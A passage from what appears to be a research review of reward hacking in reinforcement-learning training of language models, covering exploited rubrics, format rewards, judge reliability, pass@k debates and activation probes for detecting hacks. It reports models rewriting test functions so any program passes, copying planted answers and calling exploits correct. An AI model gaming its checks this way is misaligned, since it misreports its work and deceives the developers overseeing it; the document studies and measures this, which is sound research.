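On scales from 1 to 7, the trained model gained 1.07 points in completeness but lost 0.85 in factual correctness and 2.91 in conciseness. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on criteria that rewarded responses for including something, and less than 9% was on criteria that penalised errors or unwanted content. A model could therefore gain reward by adding material, even if some of it was wrong.

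The judges' instructions may explain part of the reversal. In the comparison without rubrics, the judges had to pay special attention to false claims and score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate response. This is sensible for medical advice, but it makes the judges less neutral about length. Blind ratings by doctors would better test which model was more useful.

### Higher reward with little gain in accuracy

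The gap between reward and accuracy can be even larger when the reward depends on something other than the task. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models that answer questions about images. In one experiment, they rewarded a 2B model only for the format of its responses to questions about charts. The reward rose 4.7-fold, while accuracy rose only 1.1-fold.

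These multiples aren't directly comparable, because they depend on the starting values. A reward that starts at 0.2 can rise almost fivefold, while an accuracy that starts at 80% can rise by at most a quarter. Yao and colleagues also divided the gain in accuracy by the gain in reward, which gave 0.172 for the format reward and between 0.724 and 0.769 for rewards that checked the answer. By this measure too, most of the increase in the format reward had little to do with reading charts.

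They found worse effects in a task where the model had to answer harmless questions about images and refuse dangerous ones. One reward scored only the structure of the response and strongly favoured refusals. After RL with this reward, a larger model judged 42.6% of the 2B model's responses to be reward hacking. For a 32B model the figure was 18.3%, but 54.9% of its responses were worse than those of the SFT model it started from. Adding a check against reference answers reduced the 32B model's hacking rate to 11.9%.

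Yao and colleagues also calculated the hacking rate among only the responses that earned more reward than the SFT model's response to the same question. In several runs this rate was higher than the overall rate, so exploitation was more common where the reward was higher, as with the exposed code in CodeWorld. They conclude that RL created new failures, but their measure doesn't establish this, because the SFT model's response could have had the same fault and earned slightly less reward. An evaluator would also need to check that the SFT model's response was sound.

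More detailed rewards didn't always help. On the safety task, Yao and colleagues added a reward for mentioning visual evidence, which a program checked by looking for keywords. The 2B model's hacking rate rose from 25.5% to 27.7%. On chart questions, where a language model checked the evidence, a similar addition lowered the rate from 10.0% to 8.5%. The checker's quality may explain the difference, as they argue, but the task changed as well.

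### How reliable is a stronger judge?

All these comparisons assume that the stronger judge is right more often than the training checker. Mahmoud and colleagues tested their panel against medical and science experts. They used macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for criteria marked as met and not met.

| Grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak checker) | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong checker) | 80.2 | 80.1 |
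| Unanimous panel | 80.5 | 80.3 |

The panel agreed with the experts hardly any better than the strong checker did. Its three judges agreed with one another on at least 95% of criteria, so they probably shared some errors. Mahmoud and colleagues call their exploitation rates conservative because a criterion counted as exploited only if all three judges rejected it. That rule protects against one judge's mistake, but the rate is too high if all three wrongly reject the same criterion.

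The experts also graded responses from older GPT-4 models rather than from models trained with RL against a checker. A judge may be less reliable on responses from RL-trained models. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on checker errors, describes an experiment in which models trained with reasoning judges produced responses that also fooled a stronger judge used only for evaluation. These responses won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark. If the training checker and the evaluation judge share a weakness, exploiting it can raise both scores, so the evaluation may not reveal the exploit.

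Researchers can avoid this problem by building tasks in which they know the truth. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) turned written policies into programs that check both a decision and the reasons for it, then weakened the checker in seven ways. Training on one version that accepted responses too readily produced a lower true reward than training on the exact checker in every repeat of the experiment. The difference was statistically significant in most repeats.

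*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes a similar approach for open-ended tasks by planting known biases in the judge. These experiments show cause and effect more clearly than a comparison between judges, but planted faults may be easier or harder to exploit than those in ordinary training.

### Three results for one finished model

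Cheating can also change how capable a finished model appears. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In June 2026, METR put the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it counted cheating.

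Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks of a certain length, completing three properly, passing four by cheating and failing three. Its success rate is 70% if cheating counts as success, 30% if it counts as failure and 50% if the evaluator leaves those attempts out. Depending on this choice, tasks of this length could be shorter than, longer than or equal to the model's time horizon.

Each way of scoring cheating changes what the result means. Counting it as success measures whether the model can pass the test by any means. Counting it as failure assumes the model couldn't have done the task properly. Excluding it assumes the remaining attempts are typical, which is doubtful if the model cheats more on hard tasks, as the models in Helff and colleagues' experiment did.

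METR's estimates describe a finished model and include no comparison with the model before RL, so they can't show how much of any improvement from training came from cheating. They do show that an evaluator's scoring rule can have a very large effect on the result.

### What should accompany an exploit rate?

Ulurmak and Kurban warn that METR's earlier examples of models exploiting tests don't show how common the behaviour is, because they come from particular tasks and setups. A useful exploit rate therefore needs a clear denominator. Reporting only the 12.33% for CodeWorld would have given readers a very different impression from reporting only the 42.84%.

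The report should also define an exploit and say how the evaluator detected it, whether by reading records, changing the task or examining the model's internal activity. When exploits are rare, the detector's errors can greatly distort the measured rate. If 1% of attempts are exploits, a detector that catches 80% of them but also flags 5% of legitimate attempts will flag 5.75% of all attempts, and most of those will be false alarms. Manually checking a random sample, including attempts the detector didn't flag, would let the evaluator correct the rate.

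The amount of exploitation found also depends on when in training it is measured. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), the reward from one fine-tuned math checker began to diverge from GPT-4o's verdicts only after about 450 training iterations. In Helff and colleagues' experiment, the gap appeared around step 250. An early audit of either run would have found little exploitation, so a report should give rates for several points in training and for the final model.

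Finally, the report should give the accuracy of both the base model and the trained model with the exploit removed. As in the pencil example, the difference between the two is the genuine gain.

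## Does RL add new ability or make existing ability more reliable?

An accuracy gain can be real even if the model hasn't learned to solve any new problems. The model may solve more reliably the problems it could already solve sometimes, or it may finish its reasoning before it runs out of tokens.

Greater reliability is as useful as new ability to someone who asks a question once, but much less useful to a developer who samples hundreds of programs and tests each one, because the base model would probably have produced a working program somewhere in the batch. If RL only makes existing solutions more frequent, a model that never solves a type of problem needs something else, such as solutions from a stronger model.

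### Curves that cross

Yue and colleagues tested whether RL adds new ability by giving base models and their RL-trained versions many attempts at each problem. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 and Llama models that other teams had trained with RL. Both versions of a model got the same prompt, without worked examples, and could write up to 16,384 tokens.

With one attempt, the RL-trained models were more accurate. As the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them on every benchmark. On Minerva, a 32B base model led its RL-trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Two RL-trained models known for strong results on AIME 2024 started almost 30 points ahead of their base models but eventually fell behind.

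The curves can cross. For example, suppose a base model solves each of ten problems on 10% of its attempts, and after RL it solves six of them on 90% of its attempts but never solves the other four.

| Attempts per problem | Base model: problems solved | RL-trained model: problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 54% |
| 4 | 34% | 60% |
| 10 | 65% | 60% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 60% |

Yue and colleagues conclude that RL makes right answers more likely but narrows the range of problems a model can solve. In one run, pass@1 rose during training while pass@256 fell. All six RL algorithms they compared left a large gap between the trained model's pass@1 and the base model's pass@256. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, did widen the range.

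More attempts also give a model more chances to reach the right answer by luck. Yue and colleagues checked by hand and found valid reasoning behind most of the base model's rare successes. But when Wen and colleagues counted only solutions with sound reasoning, the RL-trained model stayed ahead of the base model on AIME at every number of attempts. Luck is a weaker explanation for the programming results, because a program is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance.

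### How a rare solution disappears

RL rewards correct solutions, so it seems odd that it would remove any. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, traces the loss to the small number of rollouts that the model writes for each problem. If the base model solves a problem with probability w, a group of G rollouts contains no correct solution with probability

(1 − w)^G

For w = 1% and G = 8, 92% of groups contain no correct solution, and the model learns nothing from them. About one group in 13 contains a correct solution, which training reinforces strongly. Meanwhile, updates for other problems change the same weights and make the model's responses less varied. Before training has reinforced the rare solution enough, it can become too unlikely to appear.

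Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on competition problems from Omni-MATH. The table gives pass@k in percent, averaged over three training runs.

| Attempts (k) | Omni-MATH: base | Omni-MATH: after RL | MATH-500: base | MATH-500: after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.2 | 25.1 | 34.5 | 74.1 |
| 4 | 22.4 | 36.8 | 61.0 | 88.4 |
| 16 | 39.2 | 49.6 | 82.0 | 95.1 |
| 64 | 57.8 | 60.8 | 93.0 | 96.8 |
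| 256 | 69.1 | 68.3 | 96.2 | 97.2 |

The base model overtook the RL-trained model only on Omni-MATH, somewhere between 64 and 256 attempts, and finished just 0.8 points ahead. All three RL runs ended below the base model there, but by at most 1.5 points. On MATH-500, the RL-trained model stayed ahead throughout.

The overall change is small, but the change on hard problems is larger. Zhou found that pass@256 fell by 39 points on problems that the base model solved on roughly 0.2% to 10% of its attempts. In a set of 3,000 of these problems, the trained model failed on 654 that the base model could solve. However, the same study lists only 201 lost problems across all difficulty levels, which contradicts the count of 654 from one level, so the size of the loss is unclear.

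To test the explanation, Zhou applied GRPO only to problems that the base model had solved at least once in eight attempts, and kept the model close to its base on the rest. Losses among the hard problems fell from 654 to 91, as the explanation predicts, and pass@256 rose to 73.0%. But preserving old solutions can't by itself lift a model 3.9 points above its base, so something else must have contributed.

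Stopping early also helped. In a single run, pass@1 was 25.0% after both 300 and 1,000 updates, but pass@256 fell from 70.2% to 68.4%. The last 700 updates therefore reduced the range of problems solved without making single attempts more accurate. Whether the curves cross may depend partly on when training stops.

### Splitting a gain into three parts

Developers usually report accuracy for a single attempt under a token budget. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026), a single-author preprint, splits the change in this accuracy into three parts: finishing (completing more responses within the budget), reliability (being right more often once a response is complete), and reach (solving problems that the base model can't).

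For a budget of B tokens,

accuracy(B) = share of responses finished × share of finished responses that are correct

Write f for the first share and c for the second. The change from the base model to the RL-trained model then splits exactly into

finishing = (f after RL − f before) × c after RL

reliability = f before × (c after RL − c before)

To separate out reach, Yang gives each model eight attempts per problem. A model leaves a problem unsolved if it finishes all eight responses and all eight are wrong. This excludes problems that it missed only because it ran out of tokens. With n problems in total,

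reach = (RL-trained model's summed accuracy on problems the base left unsolved − base model's summed accuracy on problems the RL-trained model left unsolved) / n

The subtraction corrects for luck, since either model can fail all eight attempts at a problem it would sometimes solve. Finishing and reliability then cover only the problems the base model solved at least once, and the subtracted amount is added back to reliability so that the three parts add up to the total change.

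In a hypothetical set of 100 problems, the base model leaves 10 unsolved. On the other 90, it finishes 60% of its responses and gets half of those right, for an accuracy of 30%. After RL, the model finishes 90% and gets 60% of those right, for an accuracy of 54%. It also averages 10% accuracy on the 10 problems the base model left unsolved, but it fails to solve six problems on which the base model averages 10%.

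| Part | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing | 0.9 × (90% − 60%) × 60% | 16.2 |
| Reliability | 0.9 × 60% × (60% − 50%), plus 0.6 returned | 6.0 |
| Reach | 1.0 − 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Total | 49.6% − 27.0% | 22.6 |

The split between finishing and reliability depends on how we count responses that are right only because the model both finished more often and was right more often. Yang's formula counts them under finishing. Counting them under reliability instead would change the two parts to 13.5 and 8.7 points.

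### What twenty released models gained

Yang applied this method to 20 released RL-trained models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. All started from "thinking" models, which already write long reasoning before they answer. All 20 had trained on competition mathematics, and Yang tested them on mathematics and physics.

At budgets of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, changes in how often models finished their responses made up 82% of the change in accuracy (71% on physics and 92% on MATH-500). The calculation adds up the sizes of increases and decreases alike, so this isn't 82% of the gain. Some models had learned to write longer responses, so they finished less often at these budgets and lost accuracy.

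Yang then looked at problems on which the RL-trained model finished more often and scored higher than the base model when both were limited to 4,000 tokens. At that limit, the RL-trained model got 68% of its responses right and the base model got 44%. When the base model could write up to 64,000 tokens, it got 80% right. So the base model could usually reach the answer, but it often needed more than 4,000 tokens.

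The next comparison uses the token limit from each model's RL training. At that limit, the base model often ran out of tokens in four cases and finished at least 93% of its responses in the other 16. The table gives the average change in physics accuracy, in points.

| Models | Finishing | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Four whose base often ran out of tokens | +7.8 | +0.2 |
| Sixteen whose base nearly always finished | +0.2 | +3.2 |
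| All twenty | +1.7 | +2.6 |

The 0.2-point reliability gain in the first row is probably too low. The problems that these four models newly finished tend to be harder, which lowers the share they get right. On problems that both versions nearly always finished, the four models gained 2.1 points in reliability. The other 16 models all became more reliable on such problems too, and for 12 of them the uncertainty interval for the gain excludes zero.

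Average reach on physics was only 0.3 points, and no model's reach exceeded 2.1 points on any of the four test sets. With 16,000 tokens, the 18 smaller models solved 128 problems that their base models had finished eight times and got wrong each time. The base models solved 153 problems that the smaller models had missed in the same way.

Yang checked 144 of the problems that only the RL-trained model had solved, and five (3.5%) seemed to be physics that the base model couldn't do. Yang gave the base model 56 more attempts on 121 of the problems, and it solved 87. Of the remaining 34, 22 were no longer solved only by the RL-trained model when Yang generated new responses, and in nine the difference was only in the form of the answer, such as an option letter. That left three of the five. The other two were among 23 problems from a separate comparison, which Yang read without giving the base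 model more attempts.

### What can count as new?

These results depend on a narrow definition of new ability. If the base model runs out of tokens on even one of its eight attempts at a problem, solving that problem after RL doesn't count as reach. Yang found that problems the base model never got right but sometimes left unfinished accounted for about a tenth of the gain for models whose base nearly always finished, and about a third for the others. When allowed up to 64,000 tokens, the base models solved fewer than half of the problems in this group that were newly solved after RL. Counting the group as unsolved by the base model would raise reach to 6.7 points for ProRL v2 but leave it below 2 points for the other models.

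Eight attempts is also an arbitrary cutoff. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 34% chance of at least one success in eight attempts. If RL raises its success rate to 95%, whether the improvement counts as reliability or reach depends on whether any of the eight attempts before RL happened to succeed.

Yue and colleagues point out that with enough attempts, even randomly chosen tokens would eventually form a correct solution. A random text generator can't do mathematics, so "can solve" has to mean "can solve within some number of attempts". A developer who can run ten attempts per problem would reasonably treat a rise in success rate from 0.1% to 90% as a new ability, but a researcher who wants to know where the solution came from would not.

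Reach is also a net figure, so a model that gained ten problems and lost ten others of similar difficulty would have a reach of about zero. Yang's counts of problems solved by only one of the two models show the gains and losses separately.

New ability might also come from combining familiar steps in a new way. Yang took 40 problems that the base model solved on one to four of eight attempts, and had a language model identify the step that made the RL-trained model's solution succeed where one of the base model's had failed. In 12 cases, the solutions differed only in the form of the answer or in how the checker had graded it. In the rest, the language model found 26 decisive steps, all of which also appeared in other responses from the base model, as expected for problems it sometimes solves. It is more informative that in 17 of the 26 cases, the base model's wrong solution also contained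 the step but didn't carry it through.

If carrying a known step through to the end counts as a skill, RL did teach one. Yang would call it reliability.

The choice of models and problems also limits what the study could find. Distillation had already widened the range of problems the base models could solve before RL. The main physics set includes only problems that another base model could solve at least sometimes, which leaves less room for reach. Yang therefore added 671 harder physics problems without this filter, and reach still didn't exceed 1.8 points.

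### When the gain is mostly format

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang et al., 2026) measured how much of an accuracy gain was just better formatting by grading the same responses in two ways. Strict accuracy counts a correct answer only if it is inside the tag or box that the reward required, while lenient accuracy counts a correct answer anywhere in the response. In one example, the base model correctly gets 7 but omits the tag, and the RL-trained model does essentially the same arithmetic and includes the tag.

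They also looked for the change inside the model with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers can often work out what a feature represents from the text that activates it. Du and colleagues trained a single autoencoder on activity from the base model and successive stages of RL, so that each feature meant the same thing throughout.

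RL substantially changed only about ten features in a 1.5B Qwen2.5 model. The features it strengthened responded to line breaks, the start of a new step, mathematical delimiters and arithmetic operators. The features it weakened responded more to the problem's content, such as its units and the people or things in it. About 86% of the strengthening happened in the first 50 training steps.

The researchers tested whether these features caused the gain by adding the strengthened ones to the base model's internal activity while it wrote, a technique called steering.

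| Model | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Answers in the required format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| After RL | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |
| Base with steering | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |

Strict accuracy more than tripled after RL, while lenient accuracy rose by only 3.3 points. Steering produced much the same changes without training. Du and colleagues write that steering recovers about 80% of the gain from RL, but the strict scores in the table give 114%. The confidence intervals imply only about 120 test questions, so neither percentage is precise. The evidence that early RL mainly changed the format is stronger than the evidence for any exact share of the gain.

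Longer training improved more than the format. After another 2,000 steps, strict and lenient accuracy were both 40.8%, and 98.3% of answers were in the required format. Du and colleagues describe lenient accuracy as rising from 30.0% after an earlier plateau, but the other starting scores in that comparison (5.0% strict, 10.8% in the required format) match the base model. The 10.8-point rise therefore seems to cover all of training, not just the extra steps. If this test also used about 120 questions, the rise amounts to about 13 more correct answers.

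In another experiment, Du and colleagues took 29 grade-school problems that a base model got wrong when it always chose its most likely next token, but got right after RL. The base model solved all 29 within 64 sampled attempts, and a single sampled attempt was right 23.5% of the time. The model could therefore already solve all of these problems before RL, unless some of its correct answers were lucky.

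### Evidence that RL adds ability

The clearest opposing result comes from applying RL much earlier. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a 1B model from scratch on 50 billion tokens and saved copies along the way. They then trained these copies with RL alone, SFT alone, or SFT followed by RL.

RL helped surprisingly early in training. After 4 billion tokens of text, the model solved about 2% of GSM8K problems with one attempt, and RL raised this to about 18%. RL also improved pass@32 substantially. When RL followed SFT, however, pass@1 rose but pass@32 fell slightly, the same narrowing that Yue and colleagues had observed. Bansal and colleagues therefore attribute the narrowing to SFT. They argue that after SFT, the model has already seen solutions to the training questions, so RL refines those solutions instead of exploring others.

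A higher pass@32 isn't enough to establish new ability. In Zhou's experiment, the RL-trained model was still ahead at 64 attempts but had fallen behind at 256. If Zhou had stopped at 32, that run would also have looked like a gain in ability. Bansal and colleagues' comparison of two training orders doesn't have this problem, because both used 32 attempts. But when SFT came first, it had already raised pass@32, so RL had less room to improve it.

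The early results are also less dependable than they look from the averages, because some RL runs between 4 and 10 billion tokens failed to improve at all, and Bansal and colleagues report the runs that worked. On harder competition problems, RL alone was less effective relative to SFT. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematical text before RL helped more than quadrupling the model's size, so the gains seem to depend on the text the model was trained on before RL.

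They also found that generating more rollouts per question didn't change the final result of RL. If Zhou is right, more rollouts should catch more rare solutions and so preserve a wider range. The two may be compatible, since the experiments used different models and problems, but nobody has yet tested the effect of more rollouts on the hard problems where Zhou found the losses.

RL might also add ability when training runs much longer. Du and colleagues cite *ProRL* (2025) as evidence that prolonged RL can extend what a model can solve. Yang's sample includes a later version, ProRL v2, which trained for 3,000 steps on data that included science problems. It produced two of the five physics solutions that held up, and its reach would rise to 6.7 points under the looser definition. These results make it the best candidate for new ability among the 20 models. However, among the models with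 a reported training length, Yang found almost no relationship between training length and reach.

Yang also tried to teach an 8B model something new during RL. The base model rarely solved a set of hard physics problems, so Yang supplied the physical setup for each one, for example as a hint or as a full derivation from a stronger model. None of the four methods that Yang could evaluate did better than ordinary RL on new problems. A fifth method, which rewarded the model for the setup, taught it to exploit the scorer.

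When Yang trained the model repeatedly on 60 hard problems, its success rate on them rose from 10% to 28%, but it got no better at the other hard problems or at new ones. These runs were short, at most 60 updates, so they are weak evidence about what longer training could achieve.

### Giving both models the same budget

A fair comparison gives the base model everything the RL-trained model gets, but an equal token budget can still favour one of them. Three RL-trained models in Yang's study scored below their base models on physics at 16,000 tokens, but not at the longer limits used in their training. RL had taught them to write longer responses, so the 16,000-token limit cut off more of their responses. Yang recommends comparing a model with its base at or above the token limit used in RL training, and reporting the share of responses each model finishes.

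Comparing results at more than one budget also helps separate the causes. When Yang moved to the next budget above the training limit, 18 of the 20 models still became more reliable, but only 11 finished more often.

Response length also affects pass@k comparisons. If RL doubles the length of a model's responses, 100 attempts from the trained model cost twice as much as 100 from the base model. A developer who pays by the token should therefore compare 100 attempts from the trained model with 200 from the base model.

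Several other controls take little compute because they need no training. One is to add worked examples to the base model's prompt, as Du and colleagues did.

| Model and prompt | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Base, no examples | 39.6% | 36.0% |
| Base, with examples | 74.8% | 45.2% |
| After RL, no examples | 76.0% | 61.4% |
| After RL, with examples | 73.2% | 45.0% |

On GSM8K, putting the examples in the prompt without any RL gave 97% of the gain from RL. On MATH-500, it gave 36%, so the case that RL taught the model something is much stronger there. The examples made the RL-trained model much worse on MATH-500, so each model should be tested with the prompt that suits it best.

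For agents, the number of turns matters as much as the number of tokens. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) lists a "4-turn unlock" and a corrected tool description among the steps in developing a search agent. Changes like these can raise accuracy without RL, so a fair comparison gives them to the untrained agent too. Suppose an agent answers 30% of questions correctly with two turns, and 45% after RL with four turns. If the untrained agent reaches 42% with four turns, RL accounts for only three of the 15 points. Similarly, Zeng and colleagues found that a fixed rule that retried cut-off answers did about as well as their trained evaluator.

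A difference of three points is also easy to get by chance on a small test. With 36 questions, it is about one question. Verma describes an evaluation whose ranking changed when it grew from 36 samples to 500.

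## Can the model's internal activity reveal a shortcut?

A model can copy a leaked answer and still write a plausible solution around it, so a reader may miss the shortcut. While the model writes, each of its layers represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Du and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to search these activations for whatever RL had changed. Researchers can instead use probes and concept directions to look for something specific, such as a sign that the model is exploiting the checker.

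### Probes and concept directions

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads activations. To train one, a researcher collects attempts labelled as honest or as hacks, records the activations at a chosen layer and token, and fits one weight for each number. For a new activation h, the probe calculates

p(hack) = 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where w·h multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results, and b is a constant.

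A layer can produce thousands of numbers per token. With more numbers than examples, a probe can nearly always separate the two groups perfectly, even if the labels are random, so its score is informative only on held-out examples. No question should have attempts in both the training and held-out sets, or the probe may score well just by identifying the question.

Researchers often report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen hack scores higher than a randomly chosen honest attempt. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe 1. Plain accuracy can mislead when one label is much more common, so *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) uses

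recovery = (probe's accuracy − accuracy of always giving the commonest label) / (1 − accuracy of always giving the commonest label)

If 90% of attempts are honest and a probe is right 95% of the time, its recovery is only 0.5, because always guessing "honest" would already be right 90% of the time. Even a perfect score shows only that a linear classifier can read the information, not that the model uses it. Steering the model, as Du and colleagues did, can test whether it does.

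A concept direction doesn't need any examples of hacks. The researcher writes pairs of sentences that differ in one idea, and averages the differences between their activations:

d = average of (h₊ − h₋)

Suppose each activation has just two numbers, and the activations are (3, 1) and (1, 1) in one pair and (4, 2) and (1, 3) in another. Subtracting the second activation from the first in each pair gives (2, 0) and (3, −1), and d is their average, (2.5, −0.5). The score of a new activation h is h·d, which is 4.5 for (2, 1) and −0.5 for (0, 1).

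### A direction for shortcuts

Wu and Tang (2026), in *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, trained Phi-4-mini (4 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2-3B on medium and hard programming problems, and let both models rewrite the function that tests their programs. A program that compiled earned a reward of 0.5, and passing every test earned another 3. For about ten training steps, the models rewrote the tests, but their programs failed the rewritten versions. The models then tried to solve the problems properly, with little success, and from about step 25 they rewrote the tests so that any program passed.

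Wu and Tang built directions for shortcuts, deception and evaluation awareness (knowing that someone is testing the model). Each came from 60 sentence pairs on topics unrelated to programming, such as closing support tickets without fixing the problem because the metric counts closed tickets. Each direction ranked all 20 held-out pairs correctly. During RL, the average shortcut score rose with the hacking rate, and hacks scored clearly higher than both correct and incorrect honest attempts. Deception scores rose only slightly, and evaluation awareness rose in just one of the models. Wu and Tang conclude that these models represent hacking mainly as opportunistic shortcut-taking.

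The 20 correct pairs show only that the direction separates sentences like those used to produce it. The scores during RL are better evidence that it detects hacks. But every hack here contains a rewritten test function, which a simple program could find, so the activations may differ just because the text does.

Wu and Tang also used the shortcut score in training. In their more successful version, a rollout with an above-average score receives

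new reward = reward × (1 − α × σ(z))

where z is the number of standard deviations by which its score exceeds the group's mean, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), and α sets the strength. The table gives the results with α = 2. The share of problems solved comes from a test in which the models couldn't rewrite anything.

| Training | Phi-4-mini: hacks | Phi-4-mini: solved | Llama: hacks | Llama: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
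| Could rewrite tests, ordinary reward | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Could rewrite tests, reduced reward | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
| Couldn't rewrite tests | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |

Removing the shortcut direction from the models' activations during training rollouts worked less well, leaving hacking rates of 72.3% and 53.4%. Wu and Tang conclude that the signal works better when used in the training reward.

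With α = 1, Phi-4-mini still hacked 84.0% of the time, probably because the penalty was too small. A successful hack normally earns a reward of 3.5. If z is 1, the formula reduces that to 0.94, which is still more than the 0.5 for an honest program that compiles but fails. With α = 2, the reward falls to −1.62. The method therefore penalizes any rollout with a high score, and a correct solution with the same score as a hack would receive the same penalty. The description of the method seems to contain a mistake. In it, the score comes from the last token of the prompt, which is the same for every rollout in a group, so z would always be 0. Since the intervention changed the results, Wu and Tang probably took the score from a later token.

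### PRIME and early warning

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, looked for signs that appear before a model starts hacking its reward. They call what the model learns PRIME, which has three parts: judging whether a solution is correct, predicting whether a flawed checker will accept it, and explaining how a wrong solution could pass. They trained a 14B Qwen2.5-Coder model on programming problems using an incomplete set of tests with three known weaknesses. They identified hacks using a complete set of tests that did not affect the reward.

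At each checkpoint, they asked the model about the same fixed set of solutions, and two judge models scored its answers from 0 to 5. They recorded the model's activations just before each answer. For each part, they computed a direction by subtracting the average activation before low-scoring answers from the average before high-scoring ones. The table shows the approximate training step at which each part appeared.

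| Part of PRIME | In the activations | In the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Judging correctness | 22 | 27 |
| Predicting the checker | 43 | 47 |
| Explaining an exploit | 96 | 103 |

Sustained hacking, which they define as a rate of at least 25% in two consecutive evaluations, began at about step 164.

Their forecast of hacking uses the model's answers, not its activations. The forecasting score is the share of known hacks on which the model did well at all three parts. It passed 0.35 about 40 steps before sustained hacking began. The score also helped predict later hacking beyond what the current hacking rate could predict. Among checkpoints with a hacking rate below 5%, the rate twenty steps later was 5% for those with low scores and 37% for those with high scores.

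The activation directions had AUROCs between 0.85 and 0.90 on held-out examples, but they predicted the judges' scores for the model's next answer, not whether the model would hack. A developer could instead let the model answer and have the judges score it, though the warning would come four to seven steps later. Beigi and colleagues computed the directions at step 200, when hacking was already common, and applied them to earlier checkpoints. Someone watching a live run at step 22 would need directions from a previous run, which might not work on the new one.

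The claim "before visible hacking" also depends on the 25% threshold. If 3% of attempts were hacks, a developer who ran the complete tests on 200 attempts would have a 99.8% chance of finding at least one. In an example from Beigi and colleagues, the model submits an exploit as early as step 40 and describes it as correct.

EleutherAI, a research organisation, found similarly accidental-looking exploits in a 2026 experiment. At an early checkpoint, 62.5% of its model's 56 exploits followed reasoning that contained no words such as "cheat" or "bypass". EleutherAI also forecast exploits without reading activations. It gave the model the opening words of exploit-related reasoning, recorded how often an exploit followed, and weighted the result by how likely the model was to write those words itself. The trend over the first few checkpoints perfectly separated the kinds of exploit that later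 became common from those that didn't. EleutherAI considers this test too easy, because it mostly compared a model trained on exploits by SFT with models that had no such training. The method is still a useful baseline for judging warnings based on internal activity.

The strongest evidence that PRIME's directions matter is that removing them lowered the hacking rate by 26 points, while coding accuracy measured without the flawed checker fell only from 61% to 59%. But ordinary failures became more common and partly correct solutions rarer, so Beigi and colleagues don't present removal as a fix without side effects.

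They also switched one run to the complete tests at about step 180. Hacking fell from 40% to 3%, but the forecasting score stayed near 0.73. After they restored the flawed checker, sustained hacking resumed within 22 steps. Checking the outputs while the complete tests were in use would have given little sign of this. However, a model can be able to explain an exploit without being inclined to use it. An 8B Llama 3 model had the highest score in one comparison (0.82) but hacked less than the other instruction-tuned models. All of these results come from programming tasks with known weaknesses, so less obvious exploits may develop differently.

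### When the output shows as much

A small, informal experiment from 2026 shows that a near-perfect probe can add little. A 0.5B Qwen2.5 model was trained on arithmetic with a checker that accepted both the correct answer and the result of treating every minus sign as a plus. The model never found this flaw on its own, so the experimenter put the wrong but accepted number in the prompt as a previous attempt's answer and included an example of copying it. Within about five training steps, the model copied the number every time, and its true accuracy fell from 64% to zero.

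On held-out prompts, a probe separated hacks from honest attempts with an AUROC of 0.998. Comparing the answer with the number in the prompt identified every hack without a probe, and the size of the answer alone gave an AUROC of 0.98. The probe scored 0.565, barely better than chance, before the model had written anything, which is when a warning would have been most useful.

The experimenter then required the model to show its working, hoping it would copy the answer and disguise the copying as a calculation. Instead, the model learned to do the arithmetic, and its accuracy rose from 78% to 91%. This was a single run of one small model on one task. Models in Wang and colleagues' experiments did learn to write plausible reasoning around a planted answer, so disguised copying can emerge in other settings.

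In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) claim that activations give an earlier signal of reward hacking than the output does, and one that complements it. They trained classifiers on activations to distinguish a model fine-tuned on examples of hacking from one fine-tuned on ordinary instructions. Neither model was fine-tuned with RL. The classifiers then had F1 scores between 0.76 and 1 on models fine-tuned on various mixtures of the two kinds of data. But these scores measure agreement with GPT-4o's judgments of the output. A hack that a classifier caught and GPT-4o missed would count as an error, so the test can't show that activations reveal more than the output.

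### Rewarding the probe

A probe can be accurate and still fail as a reward. In a Stanford student project, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) tested this on Countdown, a puzzle that asks for an equation combining three or four given numbers to reach a target. They trained a 0.5B Qwen2.5 model with an exact checker, then fitted a probe to predict from the end of the model's reasoning whether its answer would be right. The probe's AUROC on held-out data was 0.98. Using it to choose among 16 finished attempts raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%.

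They then continued RL with the probe's score as the only reward. Over 100 steps, the score rose from 0.45 to 0.99 while accuracy fell from 57% to 32%. Most of that drop came after step 40. A second run, which started from the SFT model, lost accuracy almost immediately.

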